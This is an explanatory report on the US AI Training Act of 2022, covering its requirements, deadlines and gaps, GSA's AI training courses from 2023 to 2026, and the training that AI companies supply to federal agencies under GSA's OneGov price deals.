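# The AI Training Act and GSA's AI Training for Federal Buyers

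## What the AI Training Act requires and whom it covers

The Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act, or AI Training Act, is a United States law that requires regular training on artificial intelligence (AI) for federal employees who buy and manage technology. President Joe Biden signed it on October 17, 2022, as Public Law 117-207. The Director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and management, must provide the training in coordination with the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that runs shared federal purchasing.

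"Acquisition workforce" is the government's term for the people who work out what an agency needs, write the contracts, test what the supplier delivers and manage it afterwards. AI can be hard for them to evaluate. A contracting officer who has spent years buying vehicles or building maintenance may now have to assess a company's claims about a fraud-detection model, and the only people involved who understand the model may work for that company.

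### Origins and passage

The law's supporters described this difficulty as dependence on contractors. *Technical Talent in Government*, a chapter of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's final report of March 2021, warned that agencies which rely only on contractors for digital expertise will lose the ability to make sound purchasing decisions without them. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs quoted the warning that October in its report on the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2021). The committee added that nobody had made a concerted effort to train the civilian staff who develop, buy and manage AI, although market research projected that federal spending on AI would reach nearly $1 billion by 2023.

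Congress acted on the commission's warning, but with a much cheaper remedy, a training program, and for a different group of people. The commission's chapter addressed a talent shortage in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It mostly proposed ways to hire and develop technologists: a Digital Corps inside each agency, a civilian reserve of part-time experts, and a new degree-granting academy. The commission's earlier *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), which the Senate committee also cited, did include mandatory AI training, but as part of a package for the national security workforce.

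Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who chaired the committee, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill (S. 2551) on July 29, 2021. FedScoop's *Senators propose AI training for federal acquisition workforce* reported Portman's explanation that procurement staff should understand AI well enough to "know they are buying the right AI systems for the government." The committee approved the bill by voice vote within a week, and the Senate passed it on December 17. Representatives Carolyn Maloney and James Comer introduced a House companion in May 2022, according to Nextgov's *Senate bill to train acquisition workforce on AI gets House counterpart* (2022). The House then took up the Senate's bill and passed it on September 29, 2022. The vote was 393 to 29, according to FastDemocracy's page on the *AI Training Act*.

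In its report, the Senate committee named GSA's AI Community of Practice, a cross-agency network of staff interested in AI, as an example of the informal groups that already existed, and said such groups were no substitute for a structured and ongoing program. GSA later hosted the training through this network, which it has called the Super Intelligence (SI) Community of Practice on its website since October 2026. That does not make the training inadequate, since a network can host a structured program, but the committee plainly wanted more than an interest group that offers talks.

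### Who is in the covered workforce

Everything of substance in the Act is in section 2. There the U.S. Congress, in the *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), defined a "covered workforce" by what people do. It takes in employees of executive agencies who are responsible for any of five kinds of work:

- program management;
- planning, research, development, engineering, testing and evaluation of systems, including quality control;
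- procurement and contracting;
- logistics;
- cost estimating.

The head of an agency can add anyone else.

This definition does not depend on whether a person has ever dealt with AI, so it covers a logistics specialist who has never bought an AI product. It is much broader than the description in *Peters Bill to Help Improve Federal Workforce's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Peters's office announced the signing and said the training was for employees who purchase and manage AI. An agency lawyer or privacy officer who reviews AI contracts every week is probably not covered unless the agency head includes them.

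Congress also exempted the Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile. The Defense Department is the largest buyer in the federal government and the one that most worried the commission. Any figure for how many federal buyers have taken AI training has to exclude defense staff to be evidence about this law.

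### What the program must contain

The Director must "develop and implement or otherwise provide" a training program. The phrase "or otherwise provide" allows the Director to rely on courses that others have built, so OMB does not have to write or teach anything itself.

The purpose that U.S. Congress wrote into the Act is a workforce that "has knowledge" of what AI can do and of the risks it brings. Six topics follow, and GSA's later lectures set out to answer them:

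1. the science behind AI and how it works;
2. introductory concepts about the technical features of AI systems;
3. how AI can benefit the federal government;
4. the risks of AI, including discrimination and risks to privacy;
5. ways to reduce those risks, including efforts to create and identify AI that is "reliable, safe, and trustworthy";
6. future trends, including those that affect homeland and national security and innovation.

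Although the Act is about buyers, none of its six topics covers how to write requirements for an AI system, compare bids, test a vendor's claims or draft contract terms on data. A lecture series could cover all six and satisfy the Act without discussing contract clauses. The fifth topic comes closest, since people who can identify trustworthy AI are better placed to buy it. FedScoop reported in 2021 that contracting officers would learn how to procure trustworthy AI, but that was a generous reading of the bill.

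The Act also covers safety only briefly. The only risks it names are discrimination and risks to privacy. It introduces them with the word "including", so training can also cover others, such as security flaws, unreliable output or systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend. But the text alone gives little basis for objecting to a program that covers only the two named risks.

The Act encourages the Director to include interactive learning with technologists, scholars and other experts from the private, public and nonprofit sectors, but it doesn't require any particular teaching method. These experts can include employees of AI companies, and the Act has no conflict-of-interest rule for teachers whose employers are also selling to the people they teach.

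The Act requires the Director to "ensure the existence of a means" to understand and measure the participation of the covered workforce and to receive and consider feedback. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs summarized this as a duty to track participation and feedback, but the enacted wording is weaker, and an attendance log and a feedback form might be enough. However, because the clause specifies the covered workforce, a total of everyone who joined a webinar does not meet the requirement if the organizers cannot tell covered employees, such as a cost estimator at the Interior Department, from defense employees or staff in unrelated jobs. The clause does not require the Director to measure whether participants understood the training.

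### The deadlines

Congress fixed the first deadline and the expiry by reference to the date of signing, and set intervals for everything between. Counting from the latest permitted start gives this checklist:

| Date | What the OMB Director owes |
|---|---|
| October 17, 2023 | A first training program that covers the six topics |
| October 17, 2024, and every year after | The program again, at least once a year |
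| October 17, 2025, and every two years after | An update that adds new information and keeps the six topics covered |
| From the first program onward | A means to measure participation and to take in feedback |
| October 17, 2032 | Nothing further: section 2 loses all force |

By this count, four yearly programs and one update were due by December 2026. The dates in the second and third rows are an interpretation, because the Act does not specify whether a year runs from the deadline, from the previous session or by the calendar. If a program started early, the later dates could be earlier too. A gap of a few weeks between sessions is therefore weak evidence of a breach, but a full year with no program would be a breach under any interpretation.

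The update clause matters more than its drafters could have expected. Biden signed the Act about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Congress chose the list of topics before most federal employees had used a chatbot. The topics are broad enough to cover everything since, but a course can still comply after two years without revision, which is a long time in this field.

### What the text leaves out

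Every "shall" in the Act's operative clauses applies to the Director, who must offer the training. No employee has to attend, take a test or reach a pass mark, and no agency has to give staff time for it. Peters's office announced the signing under a headline saying the new law would "require training" for federal employees, which is true only in the sense that the training must be offered.

Any incentive to attend has to come from outside the Act. The main candidate is continuous learning points, the credits that federal acquisition staff collect to keep their professional certification. The Federal Acquisition Institute, which is responsible for training and developing the civilian acquisition workforce, records them. A course that carries points gives a certified contracting officer a reason to sign up, but no particular reason to choose AI over another subject. The Act mentions neither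 the points nor the Institute, and the points have no value for engineers and testers in the covered workforce who don't hold this certification.

The Act has no funding clause, so OMB and GSA have had to find staff and money within their ordinary budgets or get the teaching for free. In September 2021, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prices bills for Congress, estimated that OMB would need five full-time employees to create and run the program. Staff and technology would cost about $2 million a year, or $9 million over 2021–2026, if Congress appropriated the money. The estimate may not fit the final law exactly, because the Senate amended the bill on the day it passed, as the Congressional Record's index entry for the *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce (AI Training) Act* shows.

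The Act also does not require anyone to report to Congress, publish attendance figures or have an outsider check the program, and it sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Outsiders must rely on what OMB and GSA choose to release to know whether the Director has complied.

The program can be judged by two standards. The easier one is legal compliance, which requires a program that covers six topics, runs every year, is updated every two years and has some way of counting participants. The purpose clause sets a much harder standard, because its aim is a workforce that *has* knowledge. The operative clauses favor the narrow reading, so a Director who ran good courses that few people attended would have a decent legal defense, but would do little to address the problem that the Senate committee described.

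### The proposed amendment, H.R. 3775

The *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* (H.R. 3775), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would change several of these points. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, introduced it on June 5, 2025, with Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists two more Democrats, Josh Gottheimer and Eugene Vindman, as cosponsors.

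The bill would widen the covered workforce to include supervisors, management officials and staff in data or technology positions, meaning jobs that the government classifies under mathematics or information technology. It would also replace the Act's five kinds of work with the acquisition positions listed in existing procurement law. This second change could make compliance easier to check, since an agency can count positions more easily than people with a given responsibility.

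The Administrator of General Services would run the program in coordination with the OMB Director, reversing their current roles. This would bring the law into line with practice, since GSA has organized the courses. The Administrator could also incorporate the material into other training programs. GSA would have to "establish" a way to count participation, whereas OMB now only has to ensure that one exists. GSA would also have to use feedback when updating the program.

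The changes would make the content more practical. The topic on "the science underlying AI" would become an account of what AI is and how it works, and the topic on future trends would be replaced by what agencies should consider when they develop, deploy and manage AI. The amended law would also add a topic on the role of data and extend the topic on risks to include risks to the government itself. Buying would still have no topic of its own, but it might be covered under the purpose clause, which would add knowledge of GSA's requirements and best practices, set in accordance with OMB guidance. OMB's April 2025 memoranda cover how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22), so a course under the amended law would probably have to draw on both.

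The Office of Congresswoman Shontel Brown, in *Congresswoman Shontel Brown Leads Bipartisan Push to Equip Federal Workforce* (2025), promised training that includes responsible use cases and cybersecurity measures, but the bill mentions neither. The bill also leaves the main gaps in the 2022 Act. It adds no attendance requirement, test or funding, keeps the defense exemption, and still lets the whole section expire in 2032.

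Mace had sponsored a 2023 version of the proposal with Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat who died in May 2025, according to FedScoop's *Nancy Mace reintroduces federal AI training bill* (2025). At the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Full Committee Business Meeting* (2023) on July 12, Comer, by then the chairman, called the 2022 law "a great first step" and argued that employees outside acquisition also had to prepare for AI. Connolly wanted federal staff to be able to deal with the private sector knowledgeably and as equals, which is close to the commission's original worry about contractors.

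The 2023 version left the program with OMB. In *H.R. 4503, AI Training Expansion Act of 2023* (2023), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the expansion would cost $5 million over 2023–2028, again assuming five full-time staff. The committee approved the bill 39 to 2, the last action Open States lists for the *AI Training Expansion Act of 2023*.

Its successor, the *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* (H.R. 3775), has not got that far. PolicySoup's page on the bill still listed it in committee at the start of September 2026, and it appears not to have moved since. It will lapse if it does not pass both chambers before the present Congress ends in the first days of January 2027. Unless the bill becomes law, the 2022 text remains the standard for judging the training.

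## What the GSA courses taught, from 2023 to 2026

GSA held the first training under the Act from September 18 to 28, 2023, finishing 19 days before the deadline. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) designed and taught it, in partnership with GSA's AI Community of Practice and OMB's Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer. It consisted of six one-hour lunchtime lectures over Zoom. GSA's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Training Series for Federal Employees* (2023), invited all federal employees, with "specific emphasis" on the acquisition workforce, program managers, budget professionals and people who create federal systems. Anyone with a .gov or .mil address could register, including the defense staff whom the Act exempts.

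### The 2023 lectures

GSA told attendees to expect technical content because the Act required it. Its *AICoP FY23 Report* described the program as Stanford's response to the Act's requirements. The announcement does not match lectures to topics, so the pairings in this table are inferences from the titles and descriptions.

| Topic in the Act | Lecture | Speaker and date |
|---|---|---|
| The science behind AI | Navigating the AI Landscape | Peter Norvig, September 18 |
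| Technical features of AI systems | Understanding Foundation Models | Rishi Bommasani, September 21 |
| Benefits to the government | Modernizing a Mammoth: Use-Cases of Public Sector AI | Daniel Ho, September 26 or 27 |
| Risks, including discrimination and risks to privacy | Addressing Bias and Data Privacy Concerns in the Age of Algorithms | Jen King, September 26 or 27 |
| Ways to reduce the risks | Mitigating Risk: Implementing Safe & Robust AI | Anthony Corso, September 22 |
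| Future trends | The Future of AI Innovation | Fei-Fei Li, September 28 |

(GSA's announcement puts Ho before King, while the federal CIO Council's *AI Training* has them the other way round.)

The match is close for the first five topics and looser for the sixth. Congress wanted the sixth to cover trends that affect homeland and national security as well as innovation, but the description of Li's lecture is mostly about robots that learn and act in the physical world.

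None of the six lectures was about buying AI. Ho came closest, warning that obtaining and deploying the technology is not enough if an agency lacks the talent or the public's trust. Corso discussed the obstacles developers face in safety-critical systems, such as driverless cars, and how they decide what level of risk is acceptable. A contracting officer could have attended that lecture without learning what to ask a company selling a chatbot.

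Some of the material was older than the Act. At Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* in August 2022, Norvig gave a session called "Mapping the AI Landscape" and Corso co-taught one with the same title as his later lecture. The Act lets the Director rely on existing courses, so reusing the material was allowed, but it probably helps explain why the lectures were so general. GSA warned attendees that the speakers' views were not official guidance and referred them to OMB for the government's policy.

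### The 2024 series

The second series was more than three times as long. It ran from September 4 to October 29, 2024, with 21 one-hour sessions in three tracks. GSA's *Events* listing has all the titles:

- Acquisition, taught by George Washington University Law School: Government Contracts 101; Does AI Benefit the Federal Government?; Risk Management & Ethics; Data Privacy Considerations; Compliance with AI-Related Regulations; National Security AI Acquisitions; Developing a Long-term AI Acquisition Strategy.
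- Leadership and policy, taught by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy: AI Foundations for Decision Makers; AI Strategies and Insights; Risk & Mitigation; AI & Security; AI Auditing; Future Trends in AI.
- Technical, taught by Stanford HAI: Navigating the AI Landscape; Building and Training Foundation Models; Multi-modal Foundation Models; Training Cost-Effective LLMs; HELM & Benchmarking Foundation Models (HELM is a Stanford test suite for language models); Generative AI Fairness; Privacy & Security; AI Safety & Robustness.

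The 2024 sessions were free, required no prior knowledge and had no assignments, according to GSA's *2024 AI Training Series for Government Employees Frequently Asked Questions*. The agency described them as entirely new, although one technical session had the same main title as Norvig's 2023 lecture.

GSA also applied for continuous learning points for acquisition staff who stayed for an entire session. It used a poll at the end of each session to collect the email addresses of their Federal Acquisition Institute accounts, so that it could award the points after the series. GSA repeated some sessions in December for people who had missed the live ones, and it planned to put recordings on the Institute's training system by the end of March 2025. It did not release the slides.

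The tracks made the training more relevant but also easier to take only in part. Attendees could register for all three but did not have to. The science of AI was mostly in Stanford's track and future trends were in Princeton's, so a contracting officer who attended every acquisition session could still have missed several of the Act's topics. This does not breach the Act, which requires the program to cover the topics but does not require each attendee to hear them all.

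### What the acquisition track covered

Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies, and Aram Gavoor, associate dean for academic affairs, led the acquisition track, according to George Washington University (2024). Their seven sessions on buying went beyond what the law requires. The university described the audience for the whole series as policymakers and senior leaders, which doesn't seem to fit the people who write and manage contracts.

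Public evidence shows much more about which subjects the courses covered than about what they taught on each one. The main session on contract terms was "Government Contracts 101". The university's student newspaper, The GW Hatchet (2024), listed a class called "Building AI Government Contracts", which was probably an earlier title for the same session. The newspaper wrongly explained AI acquisition as buying AI businesses, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the titles. Neither title shows whether the instructors covered the terms that matter most in an AI purchase, such as who may use the government's data or how an agency can test the product after delivery.

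Risk management and ethics shared a single hour, while long-term strategy and national security purchases each had their own. National security purchases are a useful subject for this audience because the Act covers the Department of Homeland Security. GSA's *AI Training Series for Government Employees* describes the session on benefits in two sentences. The first calls customer needs and satisfaction a foundation of the procurement system. The second is about how AI may benefit the government's business, and it nearly repeats the wording of the Act's third topic.

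The only account by someone who attended the virtual classes is a testimonial in GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024). The attendee praised the professor's clarity and humor and wrote that such lessons "should become mandatory training for all Contracting Officers." GSA picked the quotation, so it is weak evidence of quality. But the attendee also called the content "high-level acquisition strategy", which suggests an overview more than practice in drafting clauses, and seven hours is only about enough time for an overview.

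### What "safety" meant in the courses

GSA named safety and privacy among the principles of the 2024 series. Safety in these courses mostly meant robustness and reliability, meaning whether a system keeps working properly when its inputs are biased or conditions change. Corso's 2023 lecture used driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft as examples, and Stanford put both safety and robustness in the title of a 2024 session. The other main concerns were bias and privacy, the two risks the Act names. King lectured on both in 2023, and in 2024 Stanford spent an hour on fairness in generative AI and another on privacy and security. Princeton's sessions on security and on auditing went somewhat beyond the minimum.

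AI safety also covers the risk that people lose control of an AI system, and the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. No title or published description from either series mentions these risks. They would have fitted into "AI Safety & Robustness", "National Security AI Acquisitions" or "Future Trends in AI", so the instructors may still have covered them. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, was one of the documents behind the 2024 series. It dealt with models that could help make weapons or evade human control, so a lecturer explaining it may well have raised the subject. The recordings would show whether any instructor did, but GSA planned to put them on a system that requires an account.

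### How the rules changed

GSA based the 2024 series on the Act, Executive Order 14110, an earlier executive order, and M-24-10, OMB's first government-wide policy on AI. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. That April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 and its separate memorandum on buying AI with M-25-22. If GSA kept to its schedule, it released the recordings after Trump revoked the order and just before OMB replaced the memoranda.

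Some of what buyers learned under the old rules still applies, but the categories have changed. OMB's earlier memorandum on buying AI centered on "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, the uses for which M-24-10 required extra precautions. The 2025 policy has one category, "high-impact" AI. Its requirements include testing before deployment, impact assessments and continuous monitoring, according to a course advertisement in Federal Publications Seminars' *Weekly Email*. The advertisement also lists a preference for American-made AI, which buyers now have to consider when comparing products.

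The Act requires the Director to update the training every two years. The 2024 sessions were new, so they could arguably count as the update due by October 2025. The Director would then have technically complied, even though the most recent course on buying AI taught rules that the government had withdrawn.

The rules have since become more specific. M-25-22 directed agencies to put certain terms in AI contracts, and GSA published a first draft of a standard clause for these terms in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). A second draft followed in June. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final clause includes changes industry groups had asked for and took effect on October 19. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its own acquisition regulation, so it already applies,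 before formal rulemaking.

A buyer first has to decide whether the clause applies. According to Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. This includes chatbots, AI agents and document tools with AI built in, but generally not AI that a contractor uses only internally. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours, and has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model's output worse. The government may run its own automated tests of the model, including for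 safety and truthfulness, and may suspend its use at any time. Someone on the government's side therefore has to understand these notices, judge whether a test result is serious and decide when to stop using a product.

These tasks call for skills that the 2024 series taught mainly outside the acquisition track. For example, the session on benchmarking models was one of Stanford's. Tillipman has continued to influence the rules. The clause defines "government usage context" as the records of AI use that reveal how the government works, and Will noted that this definition resembles a test Tillipman proposed at a GSA listening session in July 2026. Any recording of Tillipman's 2024 lectures predates these developments.

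### What followed in 2025 and 2026

GSA's public listings show no 2025 or 2026 edition of the AI Training Series. The *Events* listing had none under that name in July 2026, and by October the community's own *Events and training* page listed only one upcoming event, a hackathon. GSA keeps its record of past events behind a sign-in, so a 2025 edition could have run under another name. Stanford HAI's *Empowering Policymakers* refers to three years of training with GSA and OMB, but this probably doesn't point to a 2025 edition, because the article treats the executive order on AI as still in force and so probably dates from before January 2025. OMB could also argue that recordings available throughout 2025 were a program in themselves, though that argument works better for the yearly duty than for the duty to update.

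In 2026 GSA offered several separate events instead. The most relevant to buyers was an online symposium on June 3. GSA promised sessions on choosing models, security and privacy, and acquiring AI "in a compliant, mission-aligned way", and recommended the event to people evaluating vendors. One breakout session covered OneGov, GSA's program for negotiating government-wide prices with technology companies. But the symposium lasted only four hours, offered no learning points, and was open to contractors as well as government buyers.

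Two sessions in August were also suitable for contracting staff. On August 12, GSA hosted *Software Assurance and Securing AI* with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the government's technical guidance. The session covered large language models and AI agents, new ways to attack them, and how to reduce those threats. It carried one learning point. On August 24, GSA held *Turning AI Experiments into Acquisition Capability*, which it designed for acquisition professionals. It covered how to use AI in acquisition work with suitable human oversight. That skill is useful, but an officer who drafts documents well with a chatbot may still not know how to evaluate one for purchase.

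GSA's undated *Securing AI* webinar is more relevant to that problem. GSA gave it with OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guides, and invited acquisition professionals to a demonstration of OWASP's guide to testing AI. The webinar, too, was worth one learning point.

The most demanding course was for engineers. GSA's *Mastering Agentic AI Systems* covers AI that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Its second group began on July 14, 2026, with weekly one-hour sessions for nine weeks. Participants had to be comfortable with technical material at an intermediate software engineering level, and they had to read textbook chapters and take a quiz before each session. The topics included evaluation, reliability and safety. GSA offered credits through the accountancy profession's national registry, and the course page does not mention continuous learning points.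 The course can count toward the Act's aims for the engineers and testers in the covered workforce, but a typical contracting officer could not have followed it.

The autumn hackathon, from September to November, had an even narrower focus. Participants built AI agents and servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to data and tools. Along with the network's new name, GSA changed "Buy AI" to "Buy SI" in its website menus. Only the wording changed, and GSA's *SI Community of Practice* page still describes the same kind of cross-agency forum, with guest speakers and agency showcases at monthly meetings.

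Going by GSA's descriptions, none of these events covered all six of the Act's topics. None of the descriptions mentions the new contract clause, but GSA scheduled a webinar for October 26 on the update that would add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main set of government-wide contracts.

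## Training supplied by AI companies under the OneGov deals

As GSA's lecture series dropped out of its public listings, AI companies began training federal employees through OneGov, a program of government-wide price deals that GSA started in April 2025. Federal buyers who have had AI training since then may well have received it from a company whose product their agency was trying out.

### How training became part of the product

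Agencies used to sign separate contracts for the same software, often at different prices, according to *OneGov IT*, GSA's web page listing the deals. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates with software makers for the whole government, although many of the early offers still go through resellers. Agencies mostly order through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalog of commercial products and services at pre-negotiated prices. GSA put the Schedule's sales at more than $52.5 billion in fiscal year 2025. On August 5, 2025, GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the Schedule.

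The OpenAI deal followed a day later. Each participating agency could get a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, for $1. In the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, a GSA spokesperson explained that the Schedule price had been $191 per user per year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000.

OpenAI's OneGov deal included training. In *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025), the company offered a user community for government staff and introductory courses through OpenAI Academy, its training site. It also offered custom training platforms and guided sessions led by OpenAI or a partner, and named two consultancies, Slalom and Boston Consulting Group, as partners. Its stated aim was to help federal employees "feel confident using AI".

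In its announcement, GSA repeated most of these terms and presented the deal as support for OMB's memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22, but did not mention the AI Training Act. Neither GSA nor OpenAI published a syllabus or a number of training hours with the deal, and neither aimed the courses at acquisition staff. OpenAI asked interested agencies to contact it through their chief information officer or chief AI officer, so contracting officers would probably have heard about the courses only if the technology office told them.

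### The training terms of each deal

The other companies made very different promises. In this table, the 2025 terms for Amazon and Perplexity come from GSA's *OneGov IT* page, and most of the others come from GSA's announcements. "Usage" means charges that depend on how much an agency uses the model.

| Company | First OneGov offer | Training promised | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
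| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise, $1 per agency for a year | User community, introductory courses, guided sessions | New agreement: 50% off usage until December 31, 2028, with training |
| Anthropic | Claude, $1 for up to a year | **None**; technical support only | New agreement: 40% off usage until January 2029, with a program to help agencies implement Claude |
| Google | Gemini for Government, $0.47 per agency | **None** in GSA's announcement | Same price, extended to February 28, 2027 |
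| Microsoft | Copilot free for a year, plus other discounts | Workshops on implementation, adoption and optimization | Sign-up period ended in September 2026; some discounts last up to 36 months |
| Amazon | Up to $1 billion in credits, shared across agencies | Training and certification | Runs to December 31, 2028 |
| xAI | Grok, $0.42 per agency for 18 months | Introductory courses and, over time, custom help | Runs to March 2027 |
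| Perplexity | Enterprise Pro, $0.25 per agency | **None** listed | Runs to March 2027 |

Meta is not included because GSA's list had no entry for it in August 2026. GSA announced Anthropic's original price as $1 per agency but later listed it as $1 per user, a large difference for a department with tens of thousands of staff.

The evidence that a deal included no training is strongest for Anthropic, because technical support was the only help GSA said the company would give agencies to get started. GSA (2025) also described Google's offer at length without promising any training. But the reseller Carahsoft advertised the same offer with free implementation services "plus training" (Khalsa, 2026, *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*), so some agencies may have received it. For Perplexity, the only evidence is GSA's short list of what the deal includes. GSA's equivalent list for xAI leaves out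 introductory courses that GSA (2025) had announced, so the absence of training from Perplexity's list is weak evidence that none was supplied.

The companies also promise different kinds of training. Amazon's includes certification, which normally involves an exam, so it could leave a record of what a person learned, though mostly about Amazon's own services. GSA listed workshops among the extras in Microsoft's deal. Microsoft planned to spend $20 million on support services and workshops to help agencies control costs, cut duplicate software and adopt automation, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot is now free of cost for 12 months*. Controlling costs and cutting duplicate software are closer to a buyer's job than anything else in the table, although an agency that cuts duplicate software may end up using more of Microsoft's.

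### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's deal was the only one the government tried to end. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. GSA removed Anthropic from the Schedule and from USAi, its platform for testing AI models, and the head of GSA's purchasing arm declared the OneGov deal terminated, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). A federal court in California paused the order on March 26, and GSA then restored Anthropic's products. GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026) listed the deal again by May 7. In September, GSA extended it to October 31, according to Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026).

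For about a month, the government was trying to remove Claude, which a civil servant might have used to learn about AI. Someone who had learned how to test and compare models could have switched to another one.

The replacement came on October 27. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) described a 40% discount with no minimum spend, and a "dedicated program" to help agencies implement Claude and get the most from it. The company modeled the program on those for its private customers and planned to start it within weeks. The program is closer to training than the technical support of 2025, but its purpose is still to get agencies using Claude.

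OpenAI's second agreement took effect on October 1, 2026, and lasts 27 months. It halves the charge for tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use, and has no platform fee or minimum order. GSA said the agreement includes "training and enablement resources" but gave no details, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had named the academy, the user community and the partners. OpenAI reported that more than 1 million government employees already had access to ChatGPT, according to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

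Google kept its flat price through two extensions. Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that the second appeared on GSA's website two days after the first had run out. The offers from Google, xAI and Perplexity all end in February or March 2027, so agencies will soon have to decide whether to pay much more for tools their staff have learned to use.

When GSA announced the new OpenAI agreement, it said OneGov had saved about $1.68 billion since its launch. It attributed about $1.4 billion of this to the AI agreements, which it said had expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. GSA did not explain what prices it used for comparison. If it used the old list prices, the total includes savings on subscriptions that agencies would never have bought. The 3.5 million figure exceeds the federal civilian workforce, so it probably includes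 military personnel, who are outside the Act, or counts some people more than once. GSA did not say how many people took a course.

### How well product training fits the Act

The Act is meant to ensure that the workforce knows what AI can do and what risks it carries. An introductory ChatGPT course probably teaches what AI can do reasonably well, since employees see the model summarize a contract or draft a market survey and get some idea of how it works. How well the course covers risk is harder to judge without a syllabus. A sensible course would warn people to check the output and to keep sensitive data out of the wrong tools, but those warnings address a user's risks. A buyer also needs to know whether the agency should have the product at all, whether a competitor's is better, and what happens if it fails after thousands of people depend on it.

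GSA's *Buy SI* page tells buyers to start with the problem they need to solve and to focus on requirements "rather than specific technologies or vendor solutions". Buyers should then try products with a small group of users and check whether the agency already has a suitable tool. Someone has already made most of these choices before a course in ChatGPT begins.

How much this matters depends on the job. The covered workforce includes program managers and engineers who will have to make a product work after the agency buys it, so they need to know it well. A cost estimator gets much less from a lesson in writing prompts.

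The results that companies publish don't answer the question either. When it announced the 2025 deal, OpenAI cited a pilot in Pennsylvania in which state employees saved an average of 95 minutes a day on routine tasks, and another in North Carolina in which 85% of participants reported a positive experience. Anthropic cited a four-week pilot with 34 developers in Utah, 71% of whom reported saving at least 20 hours. The companies chose these examples, and the figures measure time saved and satisfaction, not whether employees know what to ask a company that sells a chatbot.

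### The conflict of interest

A company that trains its customers chooses what to tell them about its product. It has little reason to dwell on a rival's better test results or on how to stop using the product. GSA's new contract clause lets agencies run their own tests of a model and suspend its use, and OpenAI's second agreement incorporates GSA's AI terms. Agency staff may have to use such rights against the company that trained them, and that company is unlikely to teach them to do it well.

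The timing makes this worse. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said in GSA's announcement that agencies had wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". Staff therefore learned each product during a trial, shortly before their agency had to decide whether to pay for it. The more of their work they had built around the product by then, the harder it was to switch. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that by October 2026 agencies were struggling with their dependence on promotional prices.

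Training can be an open part of the sales plan. Carahsoft's *Microsoft 365 Copilot, Azure Cloud Services, and Dynamics 365 Procurement* page offers Copilot free in the first year, at 50% off in the second and at 25% off in the third. To get the most from the offer, the reseller advises agencies to "drive adoption through role-based training". That is ordinary advice for introducing new software, but it means that their staff come to rely on Copilot as its price goes up.

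The move to usage charges has changed the incentive again. Under the $1 deal, every extra question from a federal employee cost OpenAI money that it could only hope to recover later. Now a course that persuades people to use ChatGPT more brings in revenue immediately. Wilkinson cited a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that usage charges are hard to predict because vendors are not transparent about how they calculate them. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, pointed out that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill. GSA tells buyers to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly. A vendor could also teach these practices, but they would lead its customers to spend less.

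This argument is based on incentives. No public evidence shows that any of these courses misled anyone, and a company that oversold its product to thousands of federal employees would risk its reputation with a very large customer.

### The case for vendors as teachers

The simplest argument for company-supplied training is cost. Congress gave OMB no money for the training, and in OpenAI's and xAI's 2025 deals, it came with a product that cost an agency a dollar or less. The companies expect a return. Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* described government business as a source of prestige as well as revenue, and one that xAI in particular needed. But an agency with no training budget may reasonably prefer a course from a company with a commercial motive to none.

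Vendors can also keep their courses current. A company can revise a course the same week it changes a model, while the Act allows two years between updates. GSA's last series with a track on buying AI was in 2024, and by September 2026 OpenAI was offering agencies GPT-6 Astra.

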